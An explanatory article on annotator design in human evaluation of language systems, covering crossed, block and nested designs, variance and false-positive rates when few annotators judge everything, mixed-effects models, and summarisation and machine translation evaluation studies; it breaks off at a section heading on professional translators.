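# How many annotators, how many judgements per item: annotator design in human evaluation studies

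## What an annotator design is and why the number of people matters

In human evaluation, people judge the output of a language system, such as a summary or a translation. Researchers rely on it because automatic scores often track human opinion poorly. The people judging are called annotators, or sometimes raters, evaluators, judges, workers or, for speech, listeners. Before collecting ratings, researchers have to choose an annotator design: how many annotators take part, how many of them judge each output, and who judges which outputs.

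Suppose a newspaper has two programs, A and B, that summarise articles, and wants to know which writes more coherent summaries. It takes one article, has both programs summarise it, and asks three people to score each summary from 1 (incoherent) to 7 (perfectly coherent).

| Annotator | Score for A | Score for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Bo | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Chika | 4 | 6 | −2 |

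With Ana and Bo alone, A wins by a full point, but with Chika included, the programs tie. The newspaper needs more evidence to choose a program, but it is less obvious how to collect it. It could add articles, have more people read each article, or bring in more people overall and have each do less. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed evaluations of summarisation systems and found that most papers report only the number of documents and the number of judgements per summary, not how many people took part.

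### Items, judgements and who judges what

An item is one thing to judge, such as a sentence in a translation study. In the newspaper's study, an item is an article with both its summaries. A judgement is one annotator's rating, label or preference on one item. When the annotator scores two systems side by side, as Ana did, the judgement is a pair of scores, and the number that matters is the difference between them.

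N is the number of items, and K is the number of judgements each item receives. Their product, N × K, is called the annotation budget because it largely determines what the study costs. The annotator count, J, is the number of different people who judge items in the study. N and K alone do not determine J, which also depends on the allocation, the rule for assigning items to annotators.

In a crossed design, several annotators judge the same items. The design is fully crossed if every annotator judges every item. Here N = 6, K = 3 and J = 3:

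| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | x | x | x | x | x | x |
| Annotator 2 | x | x | x | x | x | x |
| Annotator 3 | x | x | x | x | x | x |

A block design splits the items into blocks and gives each block its own small group of annotators. Inside a block everyone judges everything, and nobody works on two blocks:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
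|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | x | x | x | | | |
| Annotator 2 | x | x | x | | | |
| Annotator 3 | x | x | x | | | |
| Annotator 4 | | | | x | x | x |
| Annotator 5 | | | | x | x | x |
| Annotator 6 | | | | x | x | x |

Both tables have six items and three judgements per item, for a total of eighteen. The block design has twice as many people, but a paper that reported only N and K would describe the two studies identically.

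In a nested design each annotator has a separate set of items, so only one person judges each item and K = 1:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | x | x | | | | |
| Annotator 2 | | | x | x | | |
| Annotator 3 | | | | | x | x |

This uses six judgements. Spending all eighteen this way would take eighteen items.

Psychologists have used these layouts for decades under other names. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) catalogues them for experiments in which participants respond to targets (faces, words, other people) under different conditions. The catalogue also applies to human evaluation, with annotators as participants, items as targets and systems as conditions. Its "replication design" is the block design above. The paper also gives a practical reason for using blocks. If 30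 people each have the patience for 15 responses, a study in which everyone sees the same targets covers 15 targets. Giving each person different targets would take 450, which may be more than the experimenter can find. Three groups of ten people, each group with its own 15 targets, cover 45.

### Harshness, preference, items and noise

Bo scored both summaries three points lower than Ana did. This difference in harshness did not affect the comparison, because each person scored both summaries and subtracting one score from the other removed it. If Ana had scored only A's summary and Bo only B's, A would have won by 6 to 2, mostly because Bo is stricter. For this reason, Judd and colleagues advise having the same people respond under both conditions where feasible.

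Raters can differ greatly in how harshly they score. In *Constraints are all you need*, a study of AI-generated landing pages, 65 raters scored pages from three ways of instructing the generator. Differences in how high or low raters scored overall made up half of the variance left after the statistical model accounted for the three approaches.

Chika poses a different problem because she prefers B where the others prefer A, and subtraction can't remove that difference. Perhaps she tolerates repetition but can't stand abrupt jumps between sentences, while Ana is the opposite. If the newspaper had happened to recruit three people with Chika's preferences, B would have won, however carefully they read.

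Items vary too. Program A might do well on football reports and badly on court cases, so the result depends on which articles the newspaper drew. The remaining variation is noise, such as a lapse of attention or one reader's odd reaction to one article.

### Three annotators or three hundred

These sources of variation combine in a short formula. Let each annotator score both systems on every item they judge, take the difference, and average the differences over all N × K pairs. The variance of that average is a measure of how far it would move about if someone ran the study again and again with fresh annotators and fresh items:

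**variance of the mean difference = a/J + b/N + e/(N × K)**

Here a is the variance between annotators in preference, b is the variance between items in how the two systems compare, and e is the remaining variance, or noise. Each source of variance shrinks with the number of independent samples the study takes of it. An annotator's preference stays the same across their judgements, so it averages out only over annotators, and a is divided by J. An article that gives system A an advantage does so for every annotator who reads it, so b averages out only over articles. Noise is new with every pair, so it averages out over all pairs. Annotator harshness does not appear because it cancelled in the subtraction.

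The formula gives the standard errors that Judd and colleagues tabulate for designs of this kind, in different symbols. Their p participants are the J annotators, and their q targets are the N items. The terms a and b are four times their participant and target slope variances, respectively, because they code the two conditions as +1 and −1.

The formula assumes that every annotator judges the same number of items and every item gets the same number of judgements. Crowdsourced studies often let people judge as many items as they like, and J then makes the study look more precise than it is. Suppose 100 items get three judgements each, with one worker judging all 100 and another 25 people judging eight each. The study has 26 annotators, but the first worker's preference carries a third of the weight in the average, and the preference term is as large as it would be with about eight annotators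 with equal workloads.

The following values are illustrative, not measurements from any study. Let a = 0.25, b = 1.0 and e = 1.5 on the seven-point scale. Annotators' leanings towards one system or the other then have a standard deviation of half a point, and articles' leanings have a standard deviation of one point. Let N = 100 and K = 3. Steen and Markert use this case to make the point about reporting that three judgements on each of 100 summaries can mean that three people judged every summary or that 300 people judged one each. The standard error in the table is the square root of the variance.

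| Annotators (J) | Items per annotator | a/J | b/N | e/(N × K) | Standard error | A difference of 0.4, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 3.2 |

Suppose the newspaper finds that A beats B by 0.4 points. By the usual convention, a difference should be at least about two standard errors from zero to be taken seriously. This one easily meets that threshold with 300 annotators, but with three, chance often produces a gap that large. The budget, N and K are the same in every row, so readers can't interpret a report that gives only N and K, because they can't tell which row the study belongs in.

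Adding annotators helps most when there are few of them. Going from three annotators to 60 more than halves the standard error, while going from 60 to 300 barely reduces it, because by then the articles contribute more variance than the people do. At that point the newspaper would do better to add articles, which it could do without spending more. If the 60 annotators judged 300 articles once each instead of 100 articles three times each, the standard error would fall from 0.14 to 0.11. Judd and colleagues give the general result: with the same number of responses per person, a nested design always has more power to detect a difference between conditions than the crossed design it replaces. However, no two people then judge the same article, so the newspaper cannot measure how far its annotators agree.

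Treating the 300 pairs as 300 independent pieces of evidence understates the standard error. It gives a variance of (a + b + e)/300 and a standard error of about 0.10, regardless of who did the judging. That figure is too small in every row of the table, and about a third of the true one in the top row. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the mistake with an example about cats. A pet-food maker tests two recipes for 28 days, one in the morning and the other in the evening, and ends up with 56 measured meals from only seven cats. The meals reflect the tastes of only those seven, but the manufacturer wants to sell to cats in general. Repeated meals let the analyst estimate each cat's tastes and allow for them, but they don't increase the number of cats in the sample.

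### Error rates, agreement, reliability and validity

A type I error, or false positive, is declaring a difference between systems when there is none. Researchers normally set their tests so that this happens 5% of the time, but that rate holds only if the standard error is right. An analyst who takes the shortcut, with its standard error of 0.10, will declare a difference whenever the gap exceeds about 0.19 points. If three annotators did all the judging and the systems are equally good, gaps that large occur more than half the time. These numbers are illustrative, but simulations that Steen and Markert built from real summary ratings also show heavily inflated type I error rates when few annotators judge everything.

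Power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. If A is better by 0.4 points, a correct analysis detects this nearly 90% of the time with 300 annotators and at most about 25% of the time with three. The 25% is an upper limit because it assumes the analyst knows a. In practice the analyst must estimate it from the study's own annotators, and three people are very few for estimating a variance. When J is small, an analysis that ignores the annotators produces many more false positives, and one that accounts for them will probably miss the difference.

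The usual way to account for variation among annotators and items is a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats both as random samples and estimates how much each varies. Studies that use one need to report whether it lets annotators differ only in harshness (a random intercept) or also in preference (a random slope). Barr and colleagues warn that models with only random intercepts can have "catastrophically high" type I error rates when the same people respond under every condition.

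In the landing-page study, a mixed-effects model estimated that the best approach scored 0.595 points higher than plain generation, with a standard error of 0.051. The model had only an intercept for each rater, so it did not account for raters favouring different approaches, and the standard error is probably too small. A second analysis averaged each rater's scores for each approach and compared the 65 sets of averages. This test does account for differences in preference, and it also found an advantage for the same approach. The second analysis is therefore a more reliable basis for claims about raters in general.

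Agreement is how far annotators give the same judgement on the same item. Researchers often correct it for chance, so that zero means no better than guessing and one means perfect agreement. Reliability is how far a repeat of the study, with new annotators or items, would give the same result. People often use agreement as evidence of reliability, but one can be high while the other is low. Steen and Markert measured reliability by splitting their judgements into halves that shared neither annotators nor documents and checking whether both halves scored the systems alike. The halves matched closely, even though agreement on individual summaries was low. This can happen because disagreement about single summaries comes mostly from a and e, which both shrink in an average over many people and many judgements.

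High agreement within a small group can be misleading because it doesn't show what another group would think. Three colleagues who trained together may agree on nearly everything, and three people from another office may agree just as closely on the opposite judgements.

A study is valid if it supports the claim made from it, including what the claim says about the quality being judged and whose judgement it describes. Steen and Markert's annotators judged coherence and repetition without seeing the source articles, which is sensible for those qualities but would not work for accuracy, because nobody can check accuracy without the original. The choice of annotators matters as much. If the newspaper wants to know what its readers find clear and all its annotators are sub-editors, adding a hundred more sub-editors will make the result more reliable, but it will still only show what sub-editors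 find clear.

### These annotators, or annotators like them

All the standard errors in the table depend on whether the result is meant to cover only these particular annotators or people like them. The first choice treats the annotators as fixed, and the second treats them as random, meaning as a sample.

Treating annotators as fixed or random can change what a study is able to conclude. If they are fixed, their preferences are part of what the study measures, not a source of error, so the a/J term drops out. The newspaper's three-annotator study then has a standard error of 0.12, and a difference of 0.4 is 3.3 standard errors from zero. If the annotators are random, the same data give a standard error of 0.31, and the difference is 1.3 standard errors from zero. Both calculations are correct, but the first supports only the claim that Ana, Bo and Chika find A's summaries more coherent.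 A paper that uses it to claim that readers in general find them more coherent is making a mistake, because that claim requires the second calculation, which doesn't support it here.

Psychological research on language had a similar problem with items rather than people. Researchers routinely treated their participants as a sample but their words or sentences as if no others existed. Herbert H. Clark criticized this practice in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). In Barr and colleagues' summary, he argued that linguistic materials have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that an analysis has to account for both. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a finding about a few dozen nouns applies to nouns in general. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated the standard tests and found that in extreme cases the false positive rate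 was at least ten times the intended rate.

Clark proposed test statistics that account for the samples of participants and items together. Many researchers thought these too conservative and adopted a looser convention, in which they ran the analysis once across participants and once across items and accepted a result that was significant in both. Barr and colleagues found that this convention also produces too many false positives when effects vary a lot between people and between items. Mixed-effects models, which handle both samples in one analysis, have been replacing it.

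By 2017 the argument had spread well beyond words, and Judd, Westfall and Kenny applied it to faces in social psychology and to therapists in clinical trials. They say many researchers are surprised that, when a study has two random samples and one of them stays small, enlarging the other raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100%. In their plot of a design with eight targets, power levels off as the number of participants climbs into the thousands. Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, raised the same point about an experiment that sent emails to more than 250,000 people, under sender names associated with Black or white Americans. Because it used only ten names, the experiment could not show how the result would change with ten others, despite the number of recipients.

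*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would balk at comparing five highly variable people with five others, yet many do this with pictures or words. Teams that evaluate language systems often do the reverse. They would never test a summariser on three articles, but they will have three people judge a hundred. With the newspaper's three annotators, even an unlimited supply of articles would only reduce the standard error from 0.31 to 0.29.

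Fixed annotators are sometimes the right choice. If three editors will decide which program the newspaper buys, and only they will use it, the study should measure their preferences. Fixed annotators are also fairly harmless where a is close to zero, as it might be when annotators only check whether a date in the summary matches the date in the article. Neither justification applies when researchers recruit a few people and write about quality in general, as is common.

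Treating annotators as random also has a weakness, because they are rarely a random sample of any population. They are whoever was available on the crowdsourcing platform, or the researchers' colleagues. Judd and colleagues' description still holds, since it only calls participants a sample of those "that might have been used". The results then generalise only to the kind of people who could have been recruited. For the newspaper, that could mean English-speaking crowd workers, and extending the results to its subscribers would take a separate argument that can't rest on the standard error.

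Researchers can also reduce a directly, by choosing annotators who are alike or training them until they apply the same standard. Judd and colleagues note that a more homogeneous sample gives more power but restricts the people to whom the result generalises. If the newspaper trains its annotators on a ten-page definition of coherence, Chika may well come to agree with Ana. But the result will then hold for people who have studied the definition, unlike the newspaper's readers.

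## Rating summaries: false positives when three people judge everything

Before running their own experiment, Steen and Markert surveyed how researchers who build summarisation systems set up their human evaluations. They searched seven computational linguistics conferences and journals from 2017 to 2019 and found 105 papers with a new system for summarising whole documents. Only 58 of these used human annotators to compare systems. Those 58 papers contained 95 separate studies, most of which did not report enough for a reader to calculate a standard error.

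| What the study reported | Studies (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Full annotator design | 26 |
| No total number of annotators | 58 |
| 1 to 5 annotators | 25 |
| 6 to 10 annotators | 3 |
| More than 10 annotators | 9 |
| A t-test or analysis of variance | 34 |
| No statistical analysis | 47 |

Almost all of the 26 fully described studies had a few annotators judge every summary. Small panels may be less common in the other studies, because a design in which everyone judges everything is easy to describe in full. Only six of the 49 crowdsourced studies gave their full design, and some of the others may have had dozens of workers with very uneven workloads.

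The t-test and the analysis of variance treat judgements, or pairs of judgements, as independent. Judgements are not independent when one person judges many summaries from the same system, as happened in nearly all the studies. Steen and Markert knew of no summarisation study that had used a mixed-effects model to account for this dependence.

### Sixty annotators in twenty blocks

For their own experiment, Steen and Markert drew 100 articles at random from CNN/DM, a widely used collection of news stories with reference summaries. Each article had five summaries, one of them the reference and the other four produced by different systems. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five and gave each block to three annotators, who worked on that block only. Each annotator therefore read 25 summaries, which is enough work to justify recruiting and instructing someone without tiring them.

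This design has N = 100, K = 3 and J = 60. Steen and Markert count every score as a judgement, so 100 articles with five summaries and three annotators each make 1,500 judgements per task. Annotators judged coherence in one task and repetition in the other. They were native English speakers from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, and they scored summaries from 1 to 7. In a parallel version, annotators ranked the five summaries of an article from best to worst.

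| Source of the summaries | Mean coherence | Mean repetition score (7 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| BART (2020) | 5.25 | 5.85 |
| Pointer generator (2017) | 4.81 | 5.63 |
| Reference summaries | 4.33 | 6.14 |
| Sentence rewriter (2018) | 4.17 | 4.88 |
| Seneca (2019) | 3.52 | 5.16 |

Agreement on individual summaries was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure) of only 0.22 for the coherence scores. But in a split-half reliability test, the five systems' average scores correlated at 0.96 between halves, averaged over 1,000 random splits.

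Alpha compares single scores, which include the effects of each annotator's harshness, preferences and lapses of attention. A system's score in one half of the data averages over 30 annotators and 50 articles. With the variances from the newspaper example (a = 0.25, b = 1.0, e = 1.5), the difference between two systems would have a standard error of about 0.20 in each half. The actual coherence scores ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, so the two halves would still rank the systems in roughly the same order despite that error.

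But they would only do so roughly. A correlation across five systems depends mostly on the distance between the best and the worst. The reference summaries and the sentence rewriter were only 0.16 points apart on coherence, which was not a significant difference, so two halves could easily disagree about which was better and still correlate at 0.96. That correlation also comes from a study with 60 annotators, so it doesn't show that a study with three would be reliable.

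Ranking worked better than scoring for coherence, with an alpha of 0.43 and a split-half correlation of 0.98. For repetition, it did worse (0.18 and 0.91, against 0.27 and 0.95 for scores). Most of the repetition scores were 7, meaning no repetition, and the ranking task did not allow ties, so annotators had to arbitrarily rank summaries that were equally free of repetition.

### The model, term by term

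To test which systems differed, Steen and Markert used a mixed-effects ordinal regression:

**logit(P(Y ≤ c)) = μ_c − (Xβ + Z_a u_a + Z_d u_d)**

- Y is the score a summary receives and c is a point on the scale, so P(Y ≤ c) is the probability of a score of c or lower. The logit turns a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.
- μ_c is the threshold for point c. A seven-point scale has six thresholds, and the distances between them can differ.
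- Xβ is the effect of the system that wrote the summary, relative to the reference summaries. This is what the study is trying to measure.
- Z_a u_a is the annotator's contribution. It contains a random intercept for how harsh or generous the person is and random slopes for which systems the person prefers.
- Z_d u_d is the same for the document. Some articles get higher scores whichever system summarised them, and some suit one system better than another.

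X, Z_a and Z_d are tables of zeros and ones that show which system, annotator and document each score belongs to. The model treats the effects in u_a and u_d as draws from normal distributions with mean zero and estimates the spread of each.

Suppose the threshold for a score of 4 is zero. An average annotator reading a reference summary of an average article then has a 50% chance of giving 4 or less. If system A has an effect of 1, the log-odds of a 4 or less for one of its summaries are −1, and the chance falls to 27%. For a harsh annotator with an intercept of −1, the chance returns to 50%. If that annotator also particularly likes A, with a slope of 0.5, the chance is 38%. The intercept shifts this annotator's scores for every system, but the slope shifts only the scores for A, so comparing A with another system doesn't cancel it.

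The thresholds are there because a rating scale gives the order of the ratings but not the distances between them. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recounts a debate of nearly a century over whether researchers may average such ratings, because the step from 6 to 7 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. This could matter for the repetition scores, which cluster at 7. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, found in simulations that ordinal mixed-effects models had more power to detect small differences between systems, especially when ratings varied a lot.

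The slopes follow the advice of Barr and colleagues to fit the "maximal" model, with every random intercept and slope the design allows. They tested this on simulated experiments, including ones in which every participant and every item appeared under both conditions, as when two systems summarise the same articles. When there was no true difference between conditions, models with only random intercepts gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% of the time with 24. The rate for maximal models was about 6% with either number of items. Adding items made the intercept-only models worse because it shrank the error those models account for without reducing the effect of participants' preferences.

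The intercept-only models' much higher apparent power came from their excess false positives. When Barr and colleagues tightened the significance threshold to bring false positives down to 5%, those models detected true differences less often than the maximal ones (53% against 59% with 24 items).

### Forty percent false positives

Steen and Markert then used their fitted model to generate artificial scores. They set β to zero, which makes all the systems equally good on average, but kept the variation between annotators and between documents. Any significant difference between systems in these data is therefore a false positive. Every artificial study had 100 documents, three judgements per summary and between three and 300 annotators. For each design, they ran 2,000 trials with the t-test and the approximate randomisation test, two common tests that ignore who made each judgement. The randomisation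 test repeatedly swaps the systems' labels at random and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the original.

With three annotators, the tests falsely found a difference at the 5% level in about 40% of trials, for both coherence and repetition. With 60 annotators, the number in the real experiment, the rate was about three points above 5%. It fell to 5% only when every annotator judged a single document and the analyst averaged the three judgements of each document before testing.

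Averaging by document accounts for the fact that the three judgements of each article share that article, but it doesn't account for the judges' preferences when the same three people judge everything. In the newspaper's study, Chika's liking for B lowers A's lead by the same amount on average in every article. The t-test estimates uncertainty from how much the lead varies between articles. A shift that all the articles share adds nothing to that variation, so the test doesn't account for the largest source of error in the study.

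The table uses the newspaper's variances to show how large the effect is. It assumes 100 articles, three judgements per article, no true difference between the programs, and a test on the article averages.

| Annotators | Articles per annotator | Standard error the test uses | True standard error | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 44% |
| 15 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 17% |
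| 60 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 5% |

These rates are close to the simulated ones. The match is partly luck, since the simulation's variances are invented and the rates depend heavily on how much annotators' preferences differ. If a were 0.05 instead of 0.25, three annotators would produce 18% false positives instead of 44%. Steen and Markert's 40% also depends on how much their Prolific workers differed. Trained annotators applying a shared definition would probably produce fewer false positives, though still more than 5% unless their preferences were identical.

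### Two ways to repair the analysis

One remedy is to analyse the scores with a mixed-effects model that includes random slopes for annotators. This works with almost any allocation, including the uneven ones that crowdsourcing produces, but it needs enough annotators to estimate how much their preferences vary. With only three annotators, the threshold for significance rises from about two standard errors to between three and four. With the newspaper's figures, that threshold is a gap of about one point on a seven-point scale.

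Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object to the advice to include every slope, because a maximal model can lose a good deal of power when some of the variances are very small. They would rather keep only the random effects that the data support. Maximal models can also be too complicated to fit. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, explains that the number of parameters grows quadratically with the number of random effects, and that a model with too many for its data typically fails to converge. Steen and Markert compared five sources of summaries, so each annotator has an intercept and four slopes. A maximal model then has 15 variances and covariances to estimate for annotators and another 15 for documents.

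Letting the data decide which slopes to keep is risky with few annotators, though. Barr and colleagues point out that such procedures also discard real effects that the study was too small to detect. Data from three annotators can seldom show that preferences vary, so an analyst who kept only well-supported slopes might drop the annotator slope and return to the inflated error rate. If the full model won't converge, it is safer to drop the correlations between intercepts and slopes but keep the slopes. In Barr and colleagues' simulations, this did almost as well as the full model, as long as the p-values came from standard tests.

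The other remedy is to average the judgements until the averages are independent, and then run an ordinary test. In Steen and Markert's experiment, this means averaging within each block, since no two blocks share an annotator or an article. A block has three annotators, five articles and 15 annotator–article pairs, so the average difference between two systems within a block has variance a/3 + b/5 + e/15. The average over 20 independent blocks has a twentieth of that variance, which is a/60 + b/100 + e/300. The formula for the whole study gives the same result, so a test on the 20 block averages will use the right standard error without separate estimates of a, b and e.

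Researchers have to plan for this before collecting judgements. If workers can judge as many summaries as they like, their choices will overlap and leave no independent groups to average. A fully crossed study is the extreme case, because all its judgements form one block and yield a single average.

### What few annotators cost in power

A correct analysis stops the false positives, but it can't make up for having too few annotators. Steen and Markert simulated studies with true differences between systems, again with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and varied the number of annotators from three to 75. Power dropped sharply with few annotators, and it dropped further for the randomisation test on block averages than for the mixed-effects model.

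Much of the extra loss comes from the small number of possible label swaps. The randomisation test swaps the two systems' labels within each block, so five blocks allow only 32 combinations. The original labelling and the one with every label swapped always produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%. With three annotators per block, a study therefore needs at least six blocks, or 18 annotators, to get a significant result from this test at the 5% level, however different the systems are.

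Steen and Markert caution that their power figures are probably too high, because they treated the differences they observed between systems as the true ones. Observed differences tend to be larger than the true ones. They therefore use the simulations only to compare designs, and their graphs aren't a reliable guide to the sample size a new study needs.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, were similarly pessimistic about statistical power. They fitted mixed-effects models to existing sets of ratings and simulated typical studies. Even where ratings varied little, a study with 100 items needed ten or more ratings per item to have adequate power to detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. They recommend larger studies, particularly with more workers per item.

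### One judgement per article

Steen and Markert's recommendation of one judgement per summary seems to conflict with the advice of Card, Henderson and colleagues because the two studies asked different questions. Card, Henderson and colleagues examined what more ratings would add when the number of items is fixed, and more ratings increase power. Steen and Markert instead asked how best to spend a fixed budget. They found that, for comparing systems, a second person's judgement on the same article is less useful than a judgement on a new article.

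With the newspaper's 60 annotators judging five articles each, both designs use 300 pairs of summaries.

| | 100 articles, three judgements each | 300 articles, one judgement each |
|---|---|---|
| a/J | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| b/N | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| e/(N × K) | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Standard error | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Power to detect a true difference of 0.3 | 58% | 77% |

Only the article term changes, because the nested design covers three times as many articles. To get the same standard error with three judgements per article, the newspaper would need 180 articles and 540 pairs, so it would pay for nearly twice as many judgements.

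The real data agreed with the theory. When Steen and Markert drew small nested and crossed samples of equal size from their experiment, the nested samples always gave system scores at least as close to the full study's, and usually closer. In their power simulations, the nested design did better at every budget, most clearly when there were few judgements.

Having 300 annotators judge one article each, all different, would reduce the newspaper's standard error further, to below 0.10. Because no two pairs would share an annotator or an article, it would be correct to treat the 300 pairs as independent evidence, which is a serious mistake in most designs. Steen and Markert consider this unrealistic for most studies because every new annotator has to be recruited and instructed.

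In a nested study, each document has only one annotator, so its peculiarities become part of the noise and an analyst can leave document effects out of the model. Leaving them out for a crossed study is an error. Judd and colleagues have seen published analyses that treat crossed data as nested, and warn that this ignores the variation between items and can seriously inflate false positives.

There are still good reasons to collect several judgements of the same article. A dependable score for each summary, for example to check an automatic metric, requires more than one opinion. Some researchers who study benchmark labels, where the spread of opinion on an item can itself be of interest, recommend collecting many judgements per item. Measuring agreement also requires overlap, which makes careless annotators easier to spot. A newspaper that wanted both overlap and a wider range of articles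 could have everyone judge a few common articles and spend the rest of the budget on separate ones.

### Other data, newer systems

Steen and Markert's experiment covered one collection of English news, two qualities that annotators could judge without reading the article, and systems that are now old. They also generated their simulated data with the same kind of model they recommend for the analysis, which gives that model an advantage. Later work with other tasks and methods supports their warning about false positives, even where the exact percentages don't apply.

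The closest parallel is *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), which retested its own leaderboard. Eight language models expressed the emotion of Bangla sentences in up to five emojis. Three fluent speakers rated all eight outputs for 290 sentences, which gave 6,960 ratings in a fully crossed design. Sadab and Sakhawat ran a paired test on the averaged ratings, which they call the near-universal method in the field, and found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When they treated the annotator as the unit of analysis, none of the 28 differences was significant.

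The 19 differences could still be real, because a test with three annotators as its units has so little power that it would probably miss real differences. But the three annotators showed little sign of sharing a ranking. All of them favoured the same system in only five of the 28 pairs, compared with about seven if each had tossed a coin for every pair. Removing one annotator could move Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and removing another could move it to last.

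Sadab and Sakhawat also traced some of the disagreement to emojis. One annotator gave markedly higher ratings to outputs with more emojis, another gave slightly higher ratings, and the third showed no clear preference. Systems differed in how many emojis they produced, so favouring emojis meant favouring particular systems, and rating more sentences would not have removed that bias. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 annotators with the same 290 sentences, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be too few, because the annotators disagreed about the systems more than the systems' averages differed. That is compatible with no true difference between the systems, in which case no panel could rank them reliably.

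The best and worst of these eight systems were 0.34 points apart on a five-point scale. Steen and Markert's summarisers were 1.73 points apart on coherence, on a seven-point scale. If systems in general have become harder to tell apart, annotators' preferences matter more than they did in 2021, because the same variation between people is now larger relative to the differences between systems.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings rather than assuming a particular distribution for annotators' preferences. They created pairs of models, one deliberately worse than the other, and asked how many ratings a test would need to tell them apart. One dataset contained social media comments that groups of raters had judged in batches of 20, much like Steen and Markert's blocks. Finding a significant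 difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the resampling ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each group of raters with its batch. Other measures needed between two and five times as many ratings.

Differences between annotators can also distort an analysis that doesn't compare systems. *Who and What?* (2026) revisits POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens (2023) used to study how people's backgrounds relate to their ratings. A model with random intercepts only for items reproduced significant effects, but all of them disappeared when random intercepts for annotators were added. Each annotator belongs to only one age group, for example, so a few harsh raters in that group can look like an effect of age. Harshness doesn't cause this problem when each annotator scores both systems.

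Mixed-effects models have since become more common in evaluations of language models, but they often omit the slopes. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), which compares answers to questions about diabetes, used random intercepts for raters and for cases. These account for strict raters and difficult cases, but not for a rater who consistently prefers the model's writing to the clinicians'. As a check, the researchers averaged the three raters' scores for each response and compared the matched pairs. If the same three people rated every response, this check has the same weakness as Steen and Markert's three-annotator simulations, because any preference the raters share affects every pair.

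## Ranking translation systems: from many crowd ratings to one professional per document

Since 2006, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run competitions in which research groups submit translation systems and people judge the output. At first the competing researchers did the judging. Crowd workers joined them later, and professional translators have since taken over. As a result, there are fewer annotators, and each does much more work. For Chinese–English, 115 crowd workers judged the systems in the 2020 competition, and six professionals later rejudged the leading ones.

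### Fifteen ratings for one segment

In 2017 WMT adopted direct assessment as its main method. An annotator reads one translated segment, usually a sentence, and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well it expresses the meaning of a human reference translation. In a later version, bilingual annotators compare the segment with the original text instead.

Some crowd workers click at random, so the tasks contain hidden checks. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators*, describe a typical task of 100 translations. Seventy come from competing systems, and the rest are ten deliberately damaged translations, ten human references and ten repeats. If a worker doesn't score the damaged versions significantly lower than the undamaged ones, the organisers discard all that worker's scores. They convert the remaining scores to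 z-scores by subtracting each worker's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A system's final score is the average of its z-scores.

These checks also removed a lot of good work. Ten damaged translations per worker are a weak test, and Mathur and colleagues found that about a third of the workers whose scores correlated above 0.6 with the consensus had failed it. In one Turkish–English dataset, two-thirds of the 256 workers failed. A statistical model that kept every worker but gave more weight to consistent ones did better than the filter. With five workers per translation, its estimates correlated at 0.72 with the consensus, compared with 0.65 for the average of z-scores.

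To find out how many of these noisy ratings a segment needs, Graham and colleagues (2015) collected two independent sets of ratings for the same segments and compared the averages. In the Spanish–English data, the correlation between the two sets was 0.41 for single ratings, 0.91 for averages of 15, and 0.97 for averages of 40. Mathur and colleagues cite this work as evidence that averages become reliable at around 15 ratings.

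The increase from 0.41 to 0.91 is what averaging should produce. A correlation of 0.41 between single ratings means that real differences between segments make up 41% of the variance and noise makes up 59%. Averaging 15 ratings divides the noise variance by 15, from 59 to about 4, so the expected correlation between averages is 41/(41 + 4), or 0.91.

Graham and colleagues needed dependable scores for individual segments because they were testing automatic metrics that score one segment at a time. But to rank systems, as with summaries, rating new segments is a better use of the budget than rating the same ones again. Suppose WMT collects 1,500 ratings per system, with the same split of 41 parts real variation to 59 parts noise. One rating on each of 1,500 segments gives the system's average a variance of (41 + 59)/1,500, or 0.07. Fifteen ratings on each of 100 segments give 41/100 + 59/1,500,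 or 0.45, more than six times as much. The gap would be smaller when comparing two systems on the same segments, because the effect of segments that are hard for both cancels out.

### What six professionals saw

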